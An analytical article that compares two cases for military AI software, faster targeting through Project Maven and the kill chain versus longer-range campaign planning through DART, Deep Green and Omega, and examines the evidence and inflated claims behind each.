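# Faster Targeting or Longer-Range Planning: Two Cases for Military AI Software

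## What the two cases claim and the time scales they concern

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) software to sort sensor data, recognize objects in images, propose targets, draft plans and manage supplies. The people who buy, build and study this software disagree about its main military value. The case for speed is that AI is mainly valuable for combining data so that forces can find, approve and strike more targets sooner. The case for longer-range planning is that AI is more valuable when it helps commanders foresee and prepare for events days to months away.

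Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, summarized the first case in March 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on February 28. Humans would always decide what to shoot, he said, but AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, opens a 2026 study with Cooper's words and extends the argument to ammunition supply and air sortie scheduling, where it still expects the gains to be mostly speed, flexibility and smaller staffs.

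Andy Markoff, who served with the US Marine Raiders, a special operations force, argues for longer-range planning. Markoff now runs Smack Technologies, which sells a planning program called Omega. In Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026), Markoff recalled the fighting around Mosul in 2016, where there were thousands of potential targets and only a handful of available weapons. Before each strike, Markoff had to consider whether a better target might turn up later, and "that was all math I was doing in my head". Markoff says Omega is meant to work out the order of strikes over a month or two so that they steadily wear down an enemy force. Although Markoff has a product to sell, the problem it addresses is real.

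Some critics of speed do not advocate planning software. In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), three researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, warn that militaries are giving up deliberation to gain speed, and that tactical results must not replace strategy.

### One target through the kill chain

Suppose an enemy truck carrying a ballistic missile drives out of its shelter. US doctrine divides the response into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is colloquially called the "kill chain", and even the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* uses the term. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a targeting manual for all the services, gives the inputs and outputs of each step.

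Finding starts before the truck moves, when analysts mark the places where launchers are likely to appear. A drone watching one of these places then picks up a long vehicle. So far the staff have only a detection, which may be a launcher that needs attention at once, one that can wait for the regular schedule, or something that belongs on the no-strike list. To fix the target, they turn more sensors on it, confirm what it is, locate it precisely enough for a weapon and estimate how long it will stay within reach. They then track it, and if they lose it, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

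Most of the checking happens in the fourth step, which is also called "target". Staff confirm that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when forces may fire. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, make sure no friendly aircraft is in the way, and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this can take a long time. In the fifth step, "engage", the headquarters sends the order and a crew fires. In the sixth, "assess", staff use sensors again to judge whether the weapon hit, what it damaged and whether to strike again.

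Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend mostly on sensors and intelligence, while the other two steps depend on people, forces and decisions. Software can therefore save time in different places. It might spot the truck in the video, match it to an available aircraft, or send the request between headquarters without anyone retyping it. The steps can also overlap, and a single armed aircraft can sometimes do nearly all of them. The total time alone does not show whether a reduction came from better detection, faster paperwork or less thorough checks.

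### Planned targets and fleeting ones

Deliberate targeting means striking targets that planners have chosen and scheduled in advance, usually through the air tasking order, a daily schedule of sorties that planners begin working on in detail about 72 hours ahead. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that appear or change too late for that schedule. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate the first with buildings and the second with vehicles. Planners can schedule a strike on a mobile target if they know enough about it in time, and a bridge can become an urgent target if enemy troops reach it sooner than expected.

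Strikes on "on-call" targets combine the two kinds of targeting. Planners prepare the strike in advance without setting a time, and crews carry it out by the dynamic process once the target appears. The missile truck could well be an on-call target. The same general standards of intelligence apply to both kinds of targeting, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staffs may have less detailed knowledge of a dynamic target at the time of the strike.

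The benefit of speed depends on the target. With the truck, a few minutes may decide whether there is still anything to hit. A fixed bridge will usually still be there tomorrow, so working faster on such targets mostly lets the same staff prepare more of them in a day. The case for speed includes both benefits, but each needs its own evidence.

### Who looks how far ahead

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions include whether a particular aircraft should hit a particular launcher. Operational decisions shape a campaign, which is a series of linked operations meant to reach a strategic aim, usually over weeks or months. An example is whether to spend the first week on launchers or on the depots and factories that supply them. Strategic decisions concern the aim itself, including what the government wants from the war and whether destroying missiles will achieve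 it. In theory, each level guides the one below it. The Lightning Press' *Joint Forces Operations & Doctrine SMARTbook*, a commercial handbook, describes planning as turning strategic objectives into operational ones, which forces then carry out through tactical actions.

In practice the connection can fail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staffs to work toward the commander's objectives, not merely to service "a list of targets". The U.S. Air Force warns of a particular danger during dynamic targeting, when people absorbed in daily details can fall into "blind target servicing", with no strategy and little thought for the enemy's next move.

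Headquarters guard against this by making different people responsible for different time periods. *Design and Planning* (Joint Staff J7, 2013), a paper from the Pentagon's joint training staff, describes how a joint headquarters usually divides them. *Balancing Integration and Synchronization in Planning* (Campbell and Fujinaka, 2025) gives the periods in hours for an Army division, a much lower level of command.

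| Time frame | Question | Joint headquarters | Army division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current operations | What is? | J3: up to a few days | G33: the fight under way |
| Future operations | What if? | J35: a few days to a few weeks | G35: 24 to 72 hours ahead |
| Future plans | What's next? | J5: a few weeks and beyond | G5: 72 to 120 hours ahead |

What counts as "long-range" depends on the headquarters. A division's planners look at most five days ahead, but in a joint headquarters that period still belongs to the J35, and the J5 handles only what is some weeks away or more. A claim that a tool helps with long-range planning therefore means little unless its maker specifies which planners it is for.

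In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on large-scale combat, Harrell (2026) describes a simpler version in which one cell runs the current fight, another prepares the next one, and a third works on whatever comes after that. Harrell's example is the US 9th Infantry Division in Normandy, which passed through another division's lines on June 14, 1944, to take over the attack. Under today's arrangement, one cell would have run that move while another finished the orders for crossing the Douve River, where the division seized bridgeheads on June 16. The plans cell would already have been working on the attack toward Barneville, on the far coast, which the division reached on June 18.

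The arrangement is fragile because urgent work draws planners away from longer-range work. Joint Staff J7 observes that when a headquarters has too few planners for the coming days, it borrows them from the group working on later weeks, and nobody prepares the next phase. Campbell and Fujinaka describe a related failure, "collapsed horizons," in which the three time frames merge under a high tempo of operations and the staff merely react. They consider it the most common fault in how divisions plan. They also describe the opposite fault, in which a plans cell looks so far ahead that its work no longer connects with anything the division is doing, and no one carries out its plans.

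### Software that advises

Nearly all the software at issue in this dispute is decision support, which gathers data and offers information or options to a person who decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data instead. Wood and colleagues use the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making by the US colonel John Boyd, to show where these systems help. Software can assemble a picture of the situation, which supports observing and orienting, and can generate and rank courses of action, which supports deciding. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out a mission, and staffs compare several before the commander picks one.

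Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack a target with no further human action. A decision support system produces a label, a list or a plan, and a person still has to act on it. Wood and colleagues treat the two separately because an objection to one does not always apply to the other. The usual worry about decision support is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, which means a person may make the decision without thinking hard about it.

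A product's name is a poor guide to which of the two cases its tools serve. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining sensor data, choosing targets and passing strike requests, hosts tools that identify objects and estimate collateral damage. According to RUSI, it also hosts tools that create, model and rank courses of action.

### Faster plans and longer foresight

People use "AI planning" to mean two separate things. One is producing a plan in less time. The other is extending the planning horizon (how far into the future a plan or planning tool reaches) and being right about more of what happens in that time.

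Markoff's description of Omega shows how easy it is to confuse the two cases. Markoff told Military Times that a staff may need about a month to plan a month or two of strikes, and one to four days to plan the next one to four days. Omega's output looks like what a human planner would write, and "we're just doing it faster", with added calculations too complicated for a whiteboard. If Omega cut that month of work to an afternoon, it would save a lot of time, and the better calculations might well improve the plan, but the plan would still cover only the same month or two.

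Software can also schedule day 40 of a plan as easily as day 2 without being able to foresee what will happen by then. The usefulness of the later schedule depends on whether the situation on day 40 resembles what the plan assumed. Smack's demonstration compares Omega's task to Amazon's problem of delivering parcels efficiently. The comparison is fair for pairing aircraft with targets, but it leaves out an enemy who can hide or shoot back after noticing a pattern in the missions.

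Faster planning could still indirectly improve foresight. Harrell estimates that a well-manned plans cell needs about two days to work through the Army's full planning process, and considers completing it every day unrealistic. If software did most of that work in an hour, the staff could compare more options, plan for next week, or issue the same plan sooner. Headquarters readily pull planners toward the nearest crisis, so the time saved may not go to longer-range planning.

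### What would count for and against each case

The case for speed depends on three claims, each of which could be false. The first is that the software shortens the time from detection to strike, or raises the number of targets a staff can handle, without raising the share of mistakes. The second is that time or staff capacity was limiting the force. The third is that the earlier or additional strikes advance the commander's objectives more than the same money and effort would have if spent on planning tools. Hitting fleeting targets that a slower force would have missed would support the case, as would a larger volume of strikes at a steady error rate. The case would be weaker if the real delays lay in munitions, aircraft or political approval, if errors grew along with the pace, or if a force hit thousands of targets and came no nearer to its aims.

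The case for planning further ahead claims a benefit that is harder to deliver. The software must lead commanders to prepare differently, and those preparations must fit later events better than an unaided staff's would have. The benefit must also exceed that of faster striking. One could test this by recording a tool's forecasts and scoring them afterward, or by giving similar staffs the same scenario, some with the tool and some without, and playing their plans against a live opponent. The case would be seriously weakened if the forecasts beyond a few days were no better than those of experienced planners, if the enemy's first adaptation made the plans useless, or if commanders ignored good forecasts. Showing that the software can write a 60-day plan in minutes would not test the claim.

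Both cases are comparative, so refuting one would not prove the other. The two kinds of tool might help with different problems, or both might matter less than the supply of munitions. The outcome of a war is also an awkward test, since a government can choose an aim that no amount of striking or planning will achieve. If a fast campaign failed to reach its aims, that would weaken the last step in the case for speed, but it would not show that planning software would have done better.

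## 1991 to 2016: early planning software and the push to strike sooner

The cases for faster targeting and for longer-range planning are both older than the AI now sold to support them. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US military used a new program to plan how to move troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia over several months, and its success encouraged more work on planning software. In the same war, US aircraft kept arriving too late to destroy Iraq's mobile missile launchers, which led to a long effort to strike faster.

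### Planning the move to Saudi Arabia

When Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was already funding planning software for US Transportation Command, the headquarters that arranges military airlift and sealift. According to *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a report by BBN, one of the companies involved, the developers demonstrated the concepts behind the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) on July 25 and August 3. They installed a first version in mid-August and soon afterward redirected the project to support the military deployment.

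A large deployment depends on a database of everything that has to move, including where each unit starts, which ports it will use and when the commander needs it. Planners found this database slow and awkward to edit. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that creating or changing one often took longer than the crisis it was for.

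DART put the database on a workstation with maps and graphs. A planner could edit the list of units, enter the available aircraft and ships and the capacity of each port, and then simulate the whole movement. Graphs compared the transport available with the transport required and showed how busy each port would be. If a port was going to be congested, the planner could reroute some units and run the simulation again.

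Berliner and colleagues report that the time between running a simulation and acting on its results fell from days to minutes. BBN reports a smaller reduction, from three days to one for routine plan analysis. Both could be right, since simulation is only part of the analysis, but both figures come from people who worked on DART.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from AI. DART grew out of a DARPA program in AI planning, but older systems already performed its main functions in some form, and Berliner and colleagues acknowledge that these were "not new capabilities". They attribute the improvement largely to modern workstations, a better database and a graphical interface, which commercial users already had.

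DART also sped up planning but did not make the future much easier to foresee. If the list of units was right, its simulation could show that a port would be overloaded in the sixth week, but the list kept changing. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, found that Central Command had no finished plan for such a war and often revised what it wanted moved. Transportation Command published schedules at about the time the ships and aircraft left, and deliveries ran up to three weeks late. The armed services' databases also tended to understate how much there was to carry.

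Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into the Desert* describes the military's main planning system, JOPES, as overwhelmed by the scale of the operation and the pace of changes. DART calculated arrival dates quickly, but it took its deployment lists from JOPES, so errors in the listed tonnage could make those dates wrong. The deployment succeeded partly because Iraq did not attack during it. GAO notes that this gave the Americans more than five months to sort out the problems.

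### Did DART repay DARPA's spending on AI?

Writers on AI often repeat that DART paid back 30 years of DARPA's investment in the field. AI researchers quoted Victor Reis making an early version of the claim, that DART justified DARPA's entire investment in AI. Reis was praising his own agency's project. The chronology in *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's work on machine intelligence, lists him as DARPA's director from April 1990 to June 1991.

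Later publications made the claim stronger. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) replaced "justified" with a financial claim, that DART had "reportedly more than offset" everything the agency had put into AI research in 30 years. Its summary gives no calculation. Tate's *Smart Planning* (1996) dropped "reportedly" and cited the department's report for a still larger claim, that DART had repaid all US government investment in AI over 30 years.

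The sum to be repaid was large. The Commerce Department put Pentagon spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA's Strategic Computing program alone was a ten-year, billion-dollar effort, although part of that money went to chips and computer design. Saving a planning staff two days per analysis could not come close to repaying such amounts, so DART would have had to save a great many flights and voyages.

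DART also arrived late for the operation. Transportation Command and US European Command used the software its developers had rushed to build during the winter of 1990–91. GAO's monthly figures show that more than a third of the cargo, excluding fuel, had moved by the end of November. BBN itself says only that DART helped plan portions of the operation.

Some savings are plausible, because the deployment wasted a lot of transport. For example, ships arrived at ports where they could not carry the waiting cargo, and aircraft sat idle at crowded bases. But none of these accounts gives the number of trips DART avoided or what they would have cost. DART was a useful tool that planners adopted in a crisis, but no published calculation supports the claim that it repaid decades of research.

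### Boyd's loop and the argument for speed

People who argue for faster targeting often cite John Boyd, the Air Force fighter pilot who devised the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop. In a dogfight, a pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a maneuver and carries it out. The maneuver changes the situation for both pilots, and the loop starts again. Boyd thought American pilots had done well in Korea partly because their F-86 jets gave them a better view and could switch between maneuvers faster than the enemy's MiG-15s.

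In briefings from the 1970s onward, Boyd extended the idea to whole armies. A force that goes through the loop faster than its enemy changes the situation before the enemy has responded to the previous change. The enemy's decisions become increasingly out of date, until its commanders are confused or paralyzed. By this reasoning, any software that shortens a step in the loop gives an advantage.

Frans Osinga, a Dutch air force officer and scholar, argues in *Science, Strategy and War* (2007) that this reading is too narrow. In the mid-1990s Boyd drew a fuller diagram centered on orientation, which is how people use their experience, culture, training and new information to make sense of what they see. Orientation influences what they look for and sometimes lets them act without a separate decision. Osinga therefore sees Boyd as mainly a theorist of adaptation, who thought the winner is the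 side that keeps correcting its picture of the war while making it harder for the enemy to do the same.

Boyd did treat tempo as a weapon, so the argument for speed has a basis in his work. But a staff that misunderstands its enemy gains little by going through the OODA loop faster, and may repeat its mistake more often. If Osinga is right, a tool that shows a commander why the plan's assumptions are failing could be worth more than one that saves ten minutes on a strike.

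### From the Scud hunt to "single-digit minutes"

In the Second World War, photographing a target and assembling a file on it could take weeks or months, according to Jones and Kinsella (2026) in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*. That pace was far too slow for hitting the mobile Scud missile launchers that Iraq used in 1991. Their crews fired and drove away, and a launcher could be miles off by the time US radar had located the launch site. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official Air Force study, found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

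After the war the Air Force set out to shorten the whole sequence. Some of the reasoning came from Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. According to *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), Marshall argued in the mid-1990s that precision strikes depended on connectivity, and that "information superiority" would therefore become central to military operations. General John Jumper, who became the Air Force's chief of staff in 2001, promoted the goal of striking fleeting targets within "single-digit minutes".

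Arming the Predator drone removed one source of delay, because the drone could now fire on a target it was tracking instead of handing it over to another aircraft that might be far away. In November 2002 the CIA used an armed Predator to kill Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen.

The Air Force came close to Jumper's goal in Baghdad on April 7, 2003, when a B-1 bomber struck a building where intelligence reports had placed Saddam Hussein. The crew dropped its bombs about 12 minutes after receiving the coordinates. Saddam survived. Human Rights Watch investigated the strike for *Off Target* (2003) and counted 18 dead civilians. It also found that all 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders had failed to kill their intended targets. The last steps of the kill chain had become very fast, but that speed did not improve the intelligence at its start.

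The 12 minutes also covered only part of the chain, as such figures often do. Grossman and Goldman describe the Real Time Regional Gateway, a system that the National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs. It combined intercepted communications with satellite images and reports from raids, and processed them in Iraq. Information that had taken days or weeks to reach troops now took hours or even minutes. This was a large gain, but those times cover only the delivery of intelligence, and a strike would still have needed a weapon and an approval.

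### Why planned strikes on Islamic State were slow

Approval was a large part of the problem in the war against Islamic State, which the United States began in 2014. Beckett (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, interviewed five Army and Air Force officers with first-hand knowledge of deliberate targeting. Four considered it too slow for the war. One recalled waiting weeks for Central Command to approve the choice of weapons.

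Beckett identifies three causes: too few people to process intelligence, too few surveillance aircraft, and too much duplicated checking. Generals sometimes had to meet to decide who got the drones. One officer said a proposed target passed through at least seven organizations. Another said different offices repeated the same intelligence reviews and estimates of civilian harm. Early in the war, targets were vetted at Central Command, almost 7,000 miles from Baghdad, and partner countries had their own checks.

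The staff at the US embassy in Baghdad got around this by inventing a procedure called "Planned Dynamic", which departed from official doctrine and could produce a strike in as little as three hours. They saved so much time by changing the procedure that this counts against the view that strikes were slow for lack of AI.

Beckett nevertheless recommends AI, and suggests that better automatic target recognition might speed up vetting or even make it unnecessary. The argument is convincing for the intelligence backlog, where software could do some of the sorting. It is weaker for approvals, because a program that can identify a truck still cannot consent to a strike on behalf of Iraq or another partner. It is also hard to tell from five interviews which of the repeated checks were pure waste and which caught mistakes.

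### Deep Green and the many possible futures

Meanwhile, DARPA's planning researchers had moved from planning transport to planning combat. In early 1992 they demonstrated SOCAP, which generated outline plans for large operations, and used DART to test whether the forces could arrive in time. A decade later, *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2002) described CADET, a program that produced detailed battle plans, including routes, timing, expected losses and supplies. Staffs typically needed two to eight hours to work out such details by hand. In its developers' experiments, CADET "compared favorably with human planners".

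Unlike these programs, which helped before a battle, Deep Green was supposed to keep planning during one. DARPA started it in 2008 under the Army officer John Surdu. Its name referred to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The system was designed to run in a continuous cycle. A commander would sketch a course of action on a digital map while describing it aloud, and the software would turn the sketch into a plan that a computer could simulate. A simulator called Blitzkrieg would run the friendly options against possible enemy ones and record where events might branch. A component called Crystal Ball would compare reports from the real battle with these simulated futures, drop those that no longer fitted and estimate which of the rest were becoming more likely. If the battle was heading toward a point for which the commander had no good option,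 the system would prompt the commander to develop one before it was needed.

Deep Green combined the two cases in an unusual way. Its simulations had to be fast only so that the commander could think further ahead. It also came closer to Osinga's reading of Boyd than most targeting software does, because Crystal Ball was meant to detect when the plan no longer matched events. But Deep Green was for brigades, whose battles last hours or days, so it would have covered a much shorter period than DART did.

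The number of possible futures was a serious problem. If each side has five options at every decision point, one round produces 25 combinations and four rounds produce 390,625, even without counting chance events. The software had to discard almost all of them, and it could easily discard the one the enemy would choose. It also needed reliable reports of where both sides were, which are often missing in a battle.

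DARPA's contractors built prototypes of Deep Green, but the Army never fielded the complete system, and the program ended in the early 2010s. Public documents cover the design much more fully than the reasons for stopping. The most durable result was the sketching and speech interface, which developers continued as Sketch-Thru-Plan, a tool that helped officers enter a plan quickly. Deep Green's central forecasting function remained unproven, and newer programs that generate courses of action face the same problem of anticipating an enemy.

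### Too much video to watch

By then the armed forces had a more immediate problem, because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were recording far more video than analysts could study. Jones and Kinsella recall that by 2010 the Air Force was worried about "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that analysts in this period sifted the footage by hand and that expanding operations meant adding people. Video was only part of the backlog. Beckett repeats General Stanley McChrystal's story of a four-foot-high pile of unexamined intelligence in a Baghdad supply closet.

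The Pentagon's leaders were also worried about China and Russia, which had built up precision weapons. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for new technological advantages, soon known as the Third Offset strategy. The United States had tried to offset larger Soviet forces with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with stealth aircraft and precision weapons from the 1970s.

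Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led the effort, put AI and autonomy at its center. He wanted machines that could learn from large amounts of data and respond to attacks that come too fast for people to handle, which fits the case for speed. He also wanted "human-machine collaboration", in which computers would help commanders make better decisions, which could have included planning further ahead.

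It was easier to start with data processing than with planning. The Pentagon already had a huge archive of drone video, people could label the vehicles in it, and anyone could check a program's answers against the picture. There was no comparable archive of campaign plans and their results to train planning software on. In April 2017, Robert Work set up Project Maven, which began by analyzing the drone video.

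## 2017 to 2022: Project Maven and the argument for speed

Within five years of its start, Project Maven had produced the Maven Smart System, which an Army corps used to find targets, get approval to strike them and send the orders to artillery. Advocates of faster targeting often cite the corps's results, especially the finding that about 20 people did targeting work that took about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

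### From drone video to a targeting system

Robert Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), created a team to turn the Pentagon's data into useful intelligence "at speed". The team's narrower first task was to build software that could detect and classify objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State, and to add it to existing military systems in 90-day rounds of work.

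Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project day to day, made modest promises in public. In July 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he wanted the software to recognize 38 classes of objects and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

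Accounts of the first trials differ. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the project's success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from its users. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, described a much rougher start. The team sent its first algorithms to a base in Somalia. The algorithms examined each frame of video separately, so the label on an object flickered as the software recognized it in one frame and missed it in the next. The algorithms also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using them.

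The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. Eventually it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had noticed. But Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky" for years. Her account is probably the more reliable of the two, since she had hindsight and spoke to Cukor every week for a year.

Cukor had wanted more than labeled video from the start. In Afghanistan, he had once taken a computer server to Kandahar by helicopter and found it of little use. He wanted a digital map that would show commanders everything their sensors had found, and he hoped Google would build it. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Cukor turned to Palantir, which sells software for combining and analyzing data. Over about six months, Palantir competed with other companies and built a pilot version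 of what became the Maven Smart System.

The project also moved from Army intelligence to artillery. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, reports that the Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven. Cukor was more interested in connecting intelligence to operations, and he found willing partners in the XVIII Airborne Corps, which Michael Kurilla commanded and where Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan coordinated the artillery. The move took money away from the intelligence staffs' plans and caused friction with them. It also meant that the software developed around striking targets, although much of the same data could have helped people plan a campaign.

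### How a detection becomes a strike

Cukor later estimated that before such software existed, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes the remark. The estimate was offhand, but it explains why combining data might save more time than a better algorithm for recognizing tanks.

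In the earlier example of the truck carrying a ballistic missile, a satellite photographs the truck, a radar picks up something moving nearby, and a listening station intercepts a radio signal. Each system may store its results in its own format. CSIS describes analysts going from one terminal to another and comparing printouts. The Maven Smart System instead puts all the reports on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces. By 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources.

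To be useful, the software also has to match reports that concern the same object. Correct matches save a great deal of effort, but a wrong match can make reports about two different trucks look like strong confirmation of one.

Computer-vision programs search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. An analyst accepts or rejects each detection, and developers use these decisions to improve later versions. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, explains that the detections appear on everyone's screen at once. The image analysts and the artillery's intelligence officer can therefore work on the same detection without one waiting for the other's report.

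Before a detection becomes a nomination, or proposed target, staff compare it with three documents that the commander has approved. One lists the types of target that matter most, another sets out how accurate and recent the information must be, and the third gives guidance on when and how to attack each type. If the detection passes, staff send it to Target Workbench, a part of the system where they rank it against other targets.

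These documents are easy to overlook in an argument about speed. The staff can decide quickly about the truck because the commander and planners had already thought about missile launchers. If they gave launchers too high a priority, or set too low a standard of proof, faster software would apply that mistake to more targets.

The next step is choosing a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target and the system lists the aircraft or launchers that could hit it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. This part matured slowly. TechSpot's *The US Department of Defense is using ML algorithms* reports that Central Command tried software that recommended weapons and plans of attack, and found that it did not perform as well as human staff.

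The request then goes up the chain of command for approval. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that once a person has approved it, the software sends the target's details and the order to fire to the Army's artillery control system. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a delay and a source of error. After the strike, staff can store their damage assessment in the same system.

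*138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes the arrangement on a deployment. Five members of the brigade worked at an air base in Qatar with a technician who supported the software. Analysts there received possible targets from the system, and operations staff checked them against the commander's objectives. The team could then send the information digitally to the brigade's fire control staff in Jordan.

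So people decide whether to accept the detection, whether the target meets the commander's standards, which weapon to use and whether to authorize the strike. The software mostly saves time between these decisions. It can also put pressure on the people making them, because they have more decisions to make each hour.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The XVIII Airborne Corps, headquartered at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, sends troops to crises at short notice. In 2020 Kurilla told his staff that he wanted the corps to become the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". His staff developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and built up to firing live weapons at practice targets.

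The first experiment took place in August 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints Bloomberg's description of a test that summer. A program searched satellite images and suggested a disused tank as a target. After soldiers confirmed the target, the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher, and a rocket destroyed the tank. Bloomberg called this the first time American soldiers had hit a target that an AI program had found and identified. O'Callaghan said it had shown "the art of the possible", but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well".

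Both descriptions can be true, because a rocket can hit a tank at the end of a slow and awkward process. Figures from another early trial suggest how slow it was. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, described the trial in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open, and the corps passed the target to a Marine missile launcher. This "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. Cogbill said that by August 2024 the corps could do it in less than a minute.

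That is an enormous improvement, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 743 minutes may include finding and confirming the tank, while the later figure may cover only sending an approved target to a launcher. The later figure cannot cover every kind of approval. Chabrier-Montijo writes proudly that in January 2023 the corps reviewed a sensitive target, one that needs special approval, within two hours.

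Much of the progress came from how the corps worked with its suppliers. Probasco describes cycles of about 90 days in which companies changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the companies changed it again. Engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments. Sometimes the project gave two companies the same task to see whose approach worked better. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps could handle targets, which left the developers free to abandon ideas that didn't help.

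The software also gave the corps data it had previously lacked, including images from military and commercial satellites, which Probasco says the Army staffs who coordinate artillery could not easily get without it. In October 2021 other services and regional commands joined an exercise and connected their own equipment. Probasco concludes that building the system was "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". As with DART, then, AI should not get all the credit for the time saved.

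The recognition software remained less accurate than people. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* summarizes tests in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. It did worse outside deserts because much of its training data came from deserts. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed when changes in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and sometimes switched algorithms off. This was sensible, but it required soldiers who knew the system well and had time to look at its mistakes.

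The gain in speed is still useful despite these accuracy figures. A program can search hundreds of square miles of imagery that analysts would never have reached, and finding 60 percent of the tanks there is better than not looking. But someone has to check what the program finds, and that takes longer when accuracy is poor.

### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hoped the system would let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. These would include decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one.

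At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If three of them had to look at each target in turn, they would have an average of 24 seconds each. Rejecting a farm tractor that the software had mistaken for a gun would take less time. Deciding whether to strike a launcher parked beside an apartment block would take far more, leaving less time for other decisions.

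In June 2023 the corps held an exercise named after the goal. Chabrier-Montijo explains that the organizers fed analysts thousands of detections from several parts of the world to put them under stress. The Army's research laboratory and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which by then ran much of Project Maven, collected the results to improve the algorithms. He does not say whether the corps reached 1,000 decisions an hour or how many of its decisions were right. The number is best treated as an ambition. It measures only quantity, so a staff could reach it by agreeing with everything the software suggested.

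### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known result comes from Probasco's study. Probasco writes that the corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps had roughly 20 people in its cell.

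If the comparison holds, a headquarters could handle the same number of targets with a hundredth of the people, or send most of them to other work. But Probasco does not define "performance" or give the figures behind it. Performance might mean targets per day, minutes per target, the share of correct decisions, or some combination. The details of the system are sensitive, which may explain the omission, but outsiders cannot check the result.

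The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. In 2003 the staff faced Iraqi forces that moved and hid, often had civilians nearby, and relied on aircraft that had other missions to fly. They could not stop and start again. In the exercise, the corps struck practice targets in places it controlled, and its staff knew that a mistake would not kill civilians. Organizers can make an exercise demanding and confusing, but staff can still work through a list of targets more easily when no enemy is trying to stop them.

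The two head counts may not cover the same kinds of work either. The figure of 20 covers only the corps's own cell, not the engineers who supported the software, the analysts who labeled its training data or the staff of at least 21 companies that worked on it. The words "benefitted from" suggest that the 2003 figure of 2,000 includes people who supported the cell from outside. If so, some of the drop occurred because work moved elsewhere and the people doing it were no longer counted. Computers, networks and commercial satellites also improved a great deal over those two decades, independently of Maven.

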